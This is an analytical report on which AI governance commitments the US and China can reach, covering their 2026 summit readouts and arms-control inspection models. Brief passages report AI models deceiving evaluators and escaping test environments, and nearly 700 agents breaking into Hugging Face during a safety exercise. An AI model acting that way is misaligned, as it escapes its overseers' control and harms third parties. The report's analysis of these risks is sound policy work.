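# Which AI governance commitments the United States and China can reach, and which they cannot

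## What the two governments have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments have talked on and off about the possible dangers of artificial intelligence since November 2023, and the talks have produced a handful of promises. The most concrete date from September 2026, when President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. According to *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Two months later, after the leaders met again in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary added that both presidents want a human involved in every major military operation. Neither government has promised the other anything about computing power or access to models.

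These are political commitments, which have no legal force and no court or penalty to enforce them. Their value depends partly on how clearly both governments have put them in writing. The strongest evidence of agreement is a joint text, which the two governments negotiate line by line. More often, each government publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, which the other need not have approved. If the same point appears in both readouts, that is nearly as good as a joint text, because each government has chosen to tell its own public. A point that appears in only one readout may be something that government wants but the other has not agreed to.

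An official's remark to a journalist is weaker still, and often open to more than one reading. During the Shenzhen trip, Trump said that he and Xi both want regulations on AI, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in the same city, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two statements are compatible if Trump meant national rules and no global ones, but without a written text nobody can tell whether Xi meant the same.

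Three technical terms recur in every proposal. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, which engineers measure in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The difference between weights and compute matters a good deal to negotiators because customs officers can count chips and stop them at a border, while a thief can copy a file of weights without removing the original.

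### The record, meeting by meeting

| Date and place | What the two sides agreed on AI | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2023, Woodside, California (Biden and Xi) | To open talks between the governments on AI | Matching readouts |
| 14 May 2024, Geneva (officials) | Nothing beyond an exchange of views | Two readouts with different emphases |
| 16 November 2024, Lima (Biden and Xi) | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching readouts |
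| May 2026, Beijing (Trump and Xi) | No AI commitment that anyone can trace to this meeting alone | A later press summary that covers May and September together |
| September 2026, New York (Bessent and He Lifeng) | No published commitment; a first AI dialogue inside the economic talks | A statement by China's Commerce Ministry; remarks by Bessent |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington (Trump and Xi) | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and an incident channel | Matching readouts, with different names for the technology |
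| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen (Trump and Xi) | To keep AI under human control | China's readout |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen (Trump and Xi) | To keep a human involved in major military operations | A remark by Bessent |

No row in the table is based on a joint text. The leaders can produce one when they want to, as Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did this autumn. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists United Nations reform, nuclear risk reduction, energy supplies and the jurisdiction of international courts as the subjects of their joint statement, but not AI.

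The Washington entry is the firmest of the Trump period. Both governments confirmed the channel, AFP reported in New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), though it judged the summit "short on breakthroughs". *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, compares the two readouts. They describe the same outcomes, but the Chinese foreign ministry wrote "AI" while the White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", and claimed that the leaders had agreed to use that term. A drafter could accept this difference, but it shows that matching readouts may still differ even on what to call the subject.

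There is little evidence of what the two governments agreed on AI at the May summit in Beijing. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* attributes an agreement to improve communication on AI-related risks to the May and September summits together. China's Commerce Ministry later called the September session in New York the first AI dialogue under the economic talks, so the May summit is unlikely to have produced more than an intention to talk. The Chinese government was reluctant to publicize even that. When an AFP reporter asked the foreign ministry on 7 September to confirm that AI talks were weeks away, spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to Phoenix TV's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

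Chinese and American accounts of what Xi and Trump agreed on AI in Shenzhen differ. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". A day later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a stronger claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* in The Straits Times. VOA found no written statement from the talks that included this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also has no specific limits on military systems. Until Beijing publishes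 something closer to Bessent's words, it is safest to say that both governments endorse human control of AI in general, and that one American official has reported an agreement to apply it to major military operations.

In September both governments announced that they would establish an incident channel. In its November coverage of Shenzhen, The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation were unclear. The reporter may have worded this loosely, but neither government has announced that the channel is working.

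### Geneva, May 2024

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, following the Woodside summit's instruction to hold government talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff), and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led a US delegation of technology and security officials. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, represented China with colleagues from several other bodies, including the science ministry and the state planning commission.

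The Americans wanted to compare how each country handles the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese wanted to discuss American technology restrictions, above all the export controls on advanced chips (rules that forbid certain sales abroad or require a licence for them). The Americans had told reporters beforehand that these restrictions were not negotiable and that they sought no joint research. Afterwards the National Security Council's spokesperson called the exchange candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry recorded a stern objection to American restrictions and "suppression" in AI, and asked that the United Nations be the main channel for global rules.

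The meeting ended without a joint statement or a date for another. Officials were still discussing a second round in August 2024, when Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, visited Beijing, but it never took place, and neither government has publicly explained why. The probable reasons are that Beijing had little to gain from a second meeting, because the Americans had ruled out the one subject on which it wanted movement, and that the November election then removed the American team. The wider dispute over technology also worsened. China restricted exports of several critical minerals to the United States in December 2024, which many observers took as retaliation for Biden's expanded chip restrictions, and added controls on rare earths in 2025 after Trump's tariffs (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*).

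Six months after the Geneva talks, with no second round in sight, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders were able to settle this narrow point while their officials' dialogue was stalled, so progress in the working-level talks is an incomplete measure of what the two countries can agree on.

### Who negotiates now

Finance and trade officials are handling the present talks. On 24 September 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the two sides, had held the first AI dialogue within the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻 published the statement in *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). This eighth round of consultations also covered tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement, according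 to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry said follow-up would stay in the same format.

This choice gives Washington and Beijing speed and rank. He Lifeng, a vice premier, outranks the department head who led the Chinese side in Geneva, and Mint describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). On 21 September, Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported from unnamed sources that the decision on a hotline now lay with Trump (*Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*). Both governments had announced the channel by 26 September, a faster pace than the Geneva format ever managed.

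The AI dialogue now depends on the trade relationship, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. According to Alaska Native News, Washington announced plans on 25 November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China's Commerce Ministry replied that it reserved the right to respond. If the truce lapses, the economic rounds may stop, and the AI dialogue has no other forum. Even if the truce holds, AI competes with easier issues for the same negotiators' time. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade is simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides may prefer to begin with something easy.

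The people who negotiate on AI risk are also involved in the dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. According to Mint, Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. China's Commerce Ministry, which speaks for China on the AI dialogue, attacks the restrictions. *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*, a report by 蕭 for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, says the ministry's spokesperson complained on 1 December that the American rules on overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors are an attempt to suppress Chinese AI. China Daily's 12 November editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had already called it contradictory for Washington to urge AI cooperation while limiting high-technology exports to China, though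 it favoured the dialogue.

This repeats the Geneva disagreement and could end the same way. Some evidence suggests that Beijing is now handling it differently. China's Shenzhen readout called for coordination on AI safety and didn't mention chip controls, even though the new rule was three days old. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that the omission reflects Beijing's emphasis on the general direction of relations. If he is right, China has for now separated AI risk from chips at the leaders' level, but it could link them again at any time.

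The format also has a gap on the military side. Bessent announced the understanding about military operations, but the two armed forces would have to work out its details in separate military channels, which he does not run. Defence officials held a crisis-communication meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times.

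### The November round

Both governments had planned the next exchange for November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) linked that dialogue to Shenzhen. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet udn, then gave a different date, reporting that the two sides had formally confirmed a round for the 27th and that preparations were under way within the economic consultations. The article cites no source. It also says the two sides promised in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, whereas the Chinese announcement had specified November.

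Searches of English- and Chinese-language news up to 4 December found no report that the round took place, and neither government appears to have published a result. The two sides may have postponed it, since 27 November was the day after Thanksgiving and two days after the tariff announcement, a poor time for an American cabinet secretary to open formal talks. They may also have met quietly by video. The Board of Trade, another product of this year's summits, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the Chinese Commerce Ministry spoke about it on the 19th, according to The Straits Times. A week without news is therefore weak evidence that the round did not take place.

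It is also possible that the governments count the Shenzhen meeting itself as the November exchange. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on 24 November, five days after the leaders met, is weak evidence against this. Its photo caption still lists the next dialogue as due in November, but an editor may have copied that from the September announcement. The round of 27 November is unconfirmed for now, so it would be premature to cite it as a second meeting of the AI dialogue.

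Trump and Xi will probably meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Doral, Florida, on 14 and 15 December, according to the AP report in Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*. The summit is their next opportunity to clarify matters, and the trade truce expires less than four weeks later.

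## How to judge whether a commitment is achievable

A commitment between the United States and China can fail because the two governments never agree to it, or because it doesn't hold after they sign. Arms control specialists mostly focus on the second problem, asking how each side could prove its compliance without making itself easier to spy on. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that we should first ask why adversaries would negotiate at all. A commitment can have one problem without the other, since governments readily sign loose promises that nobody could check and sometimes refuse strict ones that both sides would have kept.

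Five tests cover both stages.

1. Shared harm: do both countries lose if the harm occurs?
2. Relative position: does keeping the promise weaken either country against the other?
3. Clear terms: can negotiators define the promise closely enough that both sides would recognize a breach?
4. Visible breaches: can each side detect cheating without either of them exposing its secrets?
5. Domestic control: can each government make its own companies and armed forces comply?

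Whether governments sign a commitment depends mostly on whether they share the harm it addresses and how it would affect their position relative to each other. Once they have signed, compliance depends mostly on whether breaches are visible and whether each government can control the relevant actors at home. Vague wording makes a commitment easier to sign but makes breaches harder to prove.

### Applying the tests

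The test of shared harm depends on what each government believes about AI, and those beliefs have changed quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Chinese delegates at the Geneva talks of May 2024 treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. Two years later, Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, alarmed officials in both capitals. A Chinese technical committee has since issued guidance on models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The guidance is modest evidence of what Xi thinks, but it shows that Chinese experts now describe several of the risks that worry Americans.

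Even when both countries fear the same harm, one may refuse a deal because the other would gain more from it. This problem, which political scientists call relative gains, is acute in AI because the race is close. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A rule that freezes both countries where they stand would protect the leader's advantage, and one that spreads technology would help the follower reduce it. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

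*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that governments have pursued arms control for advantage as well as for disarmament and stability, and that the Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A drafter should therefore ask which country would be better placed in two years if both kept the promise. If the commitment favours one country, a concession elsewhere might balance it, but that concession has to pass the same tests.

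The agreed incident channel shows why definitions matter. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether its text defines an "incident" as a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A government that had promised to report "serious incidents" could keep quiet about a stolen model and still claim to have complied.

Even if both governments are sincere, they can fail to control their own companies. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge, a consultancy, told VOA that each country would first need a system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents, because a government cannot share information it does not have. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public on the mainland, and they let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. Zhao says the guidance on deception and escape is not binding. He notes that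 in the United States, placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories is still a proposal. Companies can also breach a commitment without any official intending it. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Threatening to punish a government prevents that kind of breach only if the threat leads it to supervise its companies better.

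### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a government has signed and is now considering whether to cheat in secret. Count the value of complying as zero and measure everything else against it. Cheating gains G if nobody notices, and it costs L if the other side finds out in time to respond. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Complying is better when this is below zero, which means that G is less than p × (G + L). Rearranged, the condition for compliance is

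p > G / (G + L).

This is a simple inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a model of an inspector who checks whether someone is keeping a legal obligation that they may have an interest in breaking. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter a violation if the expected gain from it is smaller than the gain from behaving legally.

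The numbers below are invented, and only the ratio between G and L matters.

| Case | G | L | Cheating does not pay if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large secret gain and a weak response | 9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| A small secret gain and a heavy response | 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Silence on a warning line | 0.1 | 9 | about 0.01 |

With G at 9 and L at 1, a government that cheats and expects to be caught half the time still comes out 4 ahead on average. The warning line needs almost no monitoring because a government that hides an accident avoids little more than embarrassment, and if discovered, it has damaged a line that it may need itself. This does not hold for an accident that would expose a secret military programme, because hiding the accident also keeps the programme secret, so G is no longer small.

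Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same logic to a possible US-China pause in frontier AI. In an example with illustrative values, not estimates, a country receives 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond, and 1.0 if both race. G is therefore 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and L is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0), so a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter secret advances. Gan says no evidence guides two of the main inputs, the value a country puts on survival and the value it puts on strategic control.

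A 32% chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. If the other government can tolerate only a 10% chance of a successful breakout, it needs a 90% chance of detection, however unattractive cheating looks on average. Hawks who demand near-certain detection and economists who find a third sufficient may disagree because the hawks are asking how to stop a breakout from succeeding, while the economists are asking how to deter one.

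The example also shows how shared harm reduces the need for inspection. Gan gives a lone secret advance a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, which would ruin the cheater too. Raising that chance to 34% in his formula, with everything else unchanged, makes a secret advance worth exactly as much as complying, so G falls to zero and no deterrent is needed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly describes a country as defecting if, for that country, a better chance of winning the race outweighs the added risk of catastrophe. Talks that only convince both governments of a danger can therefore partly replace inspection.

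L deserves as much scrutiny as p, because a violator who is caught loses little if the other side lets the matter drop. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) takes the sceptical view that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them, because it wants to protect the arms control process. If Beijing expected this reluctance, and L in Gan's example fell from 1.5 to 0.3, the required chance of detection would rise from 32% to 70%.

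Negotiators can also overestimate p, the chance of catching a violation. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a checking system is roughly as good as its weakest part, because a rational cheat picks the route least likely to be discovered. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 10% at hidden ones, p is close to 10%.

### What inspection gives away

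*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments often can't raise p just by spending more on it. Arms races are expensive, so rivals should prefer to agree on limits. The usual explanation for why they fail to is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, but inspectors also see other things that an enemy could exploit.

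In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to make secret arming a bad bet, but so little that the monitoring state would still rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to arm itself. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, there is no deal, even though both states would be better off with one. The main results also hold in an extension where both sides can arm, which is the relevant case for the United States and China.

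In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed no sensitive information, however strong the temptation to cheat. Monitoring could then be perfect, so a breach would be exposed at once and the other side could respond as quickly as it would have without a deal. Drafters should therefore consider what inspectors would learn before rejecting a commitment because the temptation to cheat is strong.

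Their historical evidence comes from three settings that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly turn to military use and only inspectors could have kept track of them. Britain resisted inspection partly because its stocks had run dangerously low and it did not want France to find out.

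The Cold War cases are more encouraging. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but once satellites improved, the superpowers limited missiles in SALT I without inspectors. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count because their launchers were mobile. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then decided it could not accept its own proposal. American negotiators later devised a sensor that would detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. This narrower form of inspection helped make the 1987 treaty possible.

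Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst for things that are small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian versions, especially when other secrets are kept near them. They rate cyber weapons as harder to limit than warships. Model weights, which are easy to copy, fit this description well, and the data centres that hold them are full of trade secrets. Even an incident warning may reveal something about what the sender's systems can do, which is presumably why Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability depends on how the two sides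 protect sensitive information.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same theory to argue that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but that it could work for superintelligence even if the trade-off is less than ideal. This is plausible if both governments fear superintelligence enough to make G small. Such fear helps much less if only one government has it.

Better sensors reduce the security risk of monitoring, and so can a third party that both sides trust and that reports only whether a state is complying. Openness also reduces the risk, but not equally for both sides. The United States was easier to watch than the Soviet Union, so Washington wanted inspections and Moscow resisted them. A similar split between Washington and Beijing seems likely. Gan's model leaves out this risk and counts only the resources that monitoring uses, so it probably overestimates what governments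 would sign.

### What the models leave out

The compliance condition describes a single decision, but governments deal with each other repeatedly. A government that cheats may lose later agreements and its reputation with other countries, which raises L. These losses matter less to a government that expects the relationship to collapse anyway, or that believes one successful breach would decide the race permanently.

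Misperception can make complying a worse choice than cheating. Let q be the chance that a government which complies is punished by mistake. The condition becomes p > (G + qL) / (G + L). With G at 1, L at 9 and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the required p rises from 0.10 to 0.19. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but acknowledge that frequent ones would make deals harder to sustain. Governments can also misjudge G, L and p, as Washington misjudged Saddam's reasons for turning inspectors away.

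Both models treat a government as a single decision-maker. Earlier scholars thought domestic politics was the main obstacle to arms control, but Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic hawks object chiefly because the other side refuses intrusive monitoring, so the trade-off is still the underlying problem. That may be right for treaties that need inspectors, but it does not explain the gap in the US-China talks after 2024, when inspections were not at issue. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue and that they did not seem particularly interested.

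These tests help compare commitments and find where each is weakest, but they don't give a reliable probability that a commitment will hold. The grid below is best filled in separately for each country, because the same commitment can pass for only one of them.

| Kind of commitment | Shared harm | Relative position | Clear terms | Visible breaches | Domestic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words about risk | | | | | |
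| Human control of military decisions | | | | | |
| Channel for AI incidents | | | | | |
| Exchange of testing methods | | | | | |
| Chips and cloud computing | | | | | |
| Limits on training and pace | | | | | |
| Access to models | | | | | |

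## Agreeing on words about risk

Agreeing on words about risk is the least demanding commitment the two governments can make to each other. It doesn't require anyone to give up chips or let inspectors into laboratories, so neither country falls behind by keeping it. Its weakness is that it is vague. A government that has promised to "exchange views" can hardly break the promise, which probably helps explain why both made it in September.

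### One draft, two names

The White House published its fact sheet on Xi's state visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) about seven hours later. The State Council, China's cabinet, published almost the same sentences on AI as the ministry. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the State Council's sentences beside the American ones, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces more of the American wording.

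| Point | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | No such clause; "AI" throughout |
| The talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
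| Next meeting | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

Apart from each government's name for the technology, the two readouts have identical wording on purpose and incidents. Both also say "The next exchange will occur", a phrase that two teams writing separately would be unlikely to both choose. Officials almost certainly agreed on the English sentences in advance, and each government then inserted its own term. The September wording is therefore closer to a joint text than a pair of readouts usually is.

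In the American text, the subject of each sentence is a useful clue to where agreement stops. "The United States and China" agreed to the incident channel, but only "the President" advocated arms control talks with Russia and China, and the Chinese list does not mention those talks. The naming clause is an exception. Washington wrote that "the two leaders" had agreed on the term, but Beijing, which had several hours to study the American text, left the clause out.

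The only dated promise in the text is due "by November" in the American version and "in November" in the Chinese one, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American version. The word "exchange" is even less precise. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the American sentence as an apparent reference to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, whereas Xinhua wrote of a "next round", which sounds more like a meeting of delegations. If a leaders' meeting counts as an exchange, the Shenzhen meeting alone kept the promise. Drafters could close this gap by writing "a meeting of the two delegations" and naming who leads them.

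### "SI" and "AI"

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because "artificial means it's fake, and it's not fake", he told reporters in September (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). His reason does not apply to the Chinese term for AI, 人工智能, because its first half means "made by people" and does not suggest a fake.

Beijing also has a practical reason to refuse the American name. In both languages, researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that far surpasses humans at nearly everything. If China adopted the name, it would either apply that word to ordinary chatbots or limit the dialogue to the most extreme systems. The White House clause covers "the applicable emerging technologies" and doesn't list them. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) treats the term simply as Trump's preferred name for AI,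 which is the natural reading. However, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the model involved was not super intelligent.

One sentence would remove the problem: "In this text, 'AI' and 'SI' have the same meaning." Neither government would have to give up its word. Without it, they will probably keep using different terms. Trump said on 20 November that Xi likes the term "SI" too, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting the day before, Xi still spoke of AI.

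### How "risks and benefits" got into the text

By China's account, the two heads of state agreed at the May summit in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said so on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, and did not mention risk.

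By September Xi was using the words that both governments later published. ChinaTechNews quotes him telling Trump on the 24th that the two sides could "exchange views on risks and benefits". In the same sentence he proposed that they "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", but the published texts neither name that hazard nor promise to act on it.

That month's politics suggest why. Each government suspected that talk of catastrophe served the other. Trump had called fears of an existential threat from AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, ChinaTechNews reports, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of "fearmongering" to help the United States. Misuse is a milder subject, but it raises the question of who is misusing AI, and the Americans had complained at Geneva about misuse by China. "Risks and benefits" implies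 no accusation, and Trump could accept the phrase after saying that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports.

The two governments can still change their wording. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their accounts of the May summit and finds "a mutually useful ambiguity", since both claimed stability but meant different things by it. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", adding a word that Chinese diplomats have long favoured. The governments agreed on a sentence about the whole relationship within four months, so officials could probably agree on one that names a hazard, if their leaders want it.

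### Guardrails in Shenzhen

The Shenzhen meeting produced stronger language but weaker texts. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) puts "minimum guardrails" in quotation marks, as though the leaders had settled on the phrase. Trump's remark to NBC on 19 November was looser. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which credits Reuters, reports him saying that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions.

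A day later at the White House, he said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ notes that nobody has announced what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He had given only a general opinion about guardrails the day before, and no one has reported any negotiation in between. A two-country arrangement would at least be consistent with his rejection of global rules in Shenzhen.

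Xi's wording has been more consistent. He called for AI to be "always under human control" in September and repeated the idea in Shenzhen two months later. The phrase could mean that a person approves what a system does, or only that the system can't escape from the people who run it. It could also mean that a state has authority over its technology companies. The narrower question of human control over weapons needs a separate text.

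In China's written readout of the Shenzhen talks, both sides pledge greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The White House had yet to release a readout when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared after the summit. The claim that the two sides agreed on "guardrails" is therefore based on Trump's spoken remarks.

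### What both governments have accepted elsewhere

| Text | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Severe risks from frontier models |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Proposed | Co-sponsored | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" civilian AI |
| UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Proposed | Helping developing countries build civilian AI |
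| Paris statement, February 2025 | Refused | Endorsed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030, adopted November 2025 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Innovation, skills and infrastructure |

Three years ago, at a summit hosted by Britain, both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which used much stronger language than they accepted this September. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and covered both deliberate misuse and unintended problems of control. Because China endorsed all of these ideas, its negotiators would find it hard to call any of them an American invention. The United States could more easily back away from them, since it endorsed the declaration under Biden and Trump's administration has moved in another direction.

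The two UN resolutions on AI show each country's priorities. The American resolution stressed safe and trustworthy systems, while the Chinese one stressed access for developing countries and called for a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase that Beijing can also use against export controls. The General Assembly adopted both without a vote, and each government supported the other's. This was easy to do because neither resolution is binding and both leave out military uses.

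The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement in Paris. The American refusal is poor evidence that Washington denied the dangers, since Vice President JD Vance's objection was to excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement did too little on national security. The American position on global institutions has hardened since. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China still wants the UN to be the main forum. A two-country text avoids this dispute, and so does a regional one limited to growth and skills, like the APEC initiative.

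### Choices for the drafter

A commitment that names a hazard is harder to reach but much more useful. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. This was also a political commitment, which each government published in its own list of results. Because the wording named an act and a purpose, outsiders could check whether behaviour changed. FireEye, an American security company, reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen, though the fall began more than a year before the agreement. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said publicly that China had gone beyond the agreement's terms. It is unclear how much the promise changed behaviour, but people could argue about it using facts. The phrase "risks and benefits" is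 too vague to support an accusation like the one the official made.

Misuse by criminals and terrorists is the easiest hazard to name, because it accuses neither state. A clause could read:

> The two sides recognize that criminals or terrorists could use frontier AI models to attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and that such models could escape the control of the people responsible for them. The delegations will discuss both dangers at every meeting of the Dialogue.

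The first sentence stays close to what both governments accepted at Bletchley. The second is modest, but a delegation would clearly breach it by refusing to discuss one of the dangers.

Definitions matter most when a word triggers a duty, such as reporting an incident, because each government then needs to know what the other thinks the word covers. They matter less in a text that only sets up talks, where negotiators could spend months defining "frontier model" and gain little. Translation makes agreement harder. English-speaking specialists mostly use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attackers, but the Chinese word 安全 means both. When Xinhua's English report has Xi warning of "security risks", he may well mean both. Scholars and former officials convened by the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked on such problems in an unofficial dialogue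 since 2019, and have produced a glossary of AI terms. Neither government has to accept it, but negotiators could save time by borrowing from it.

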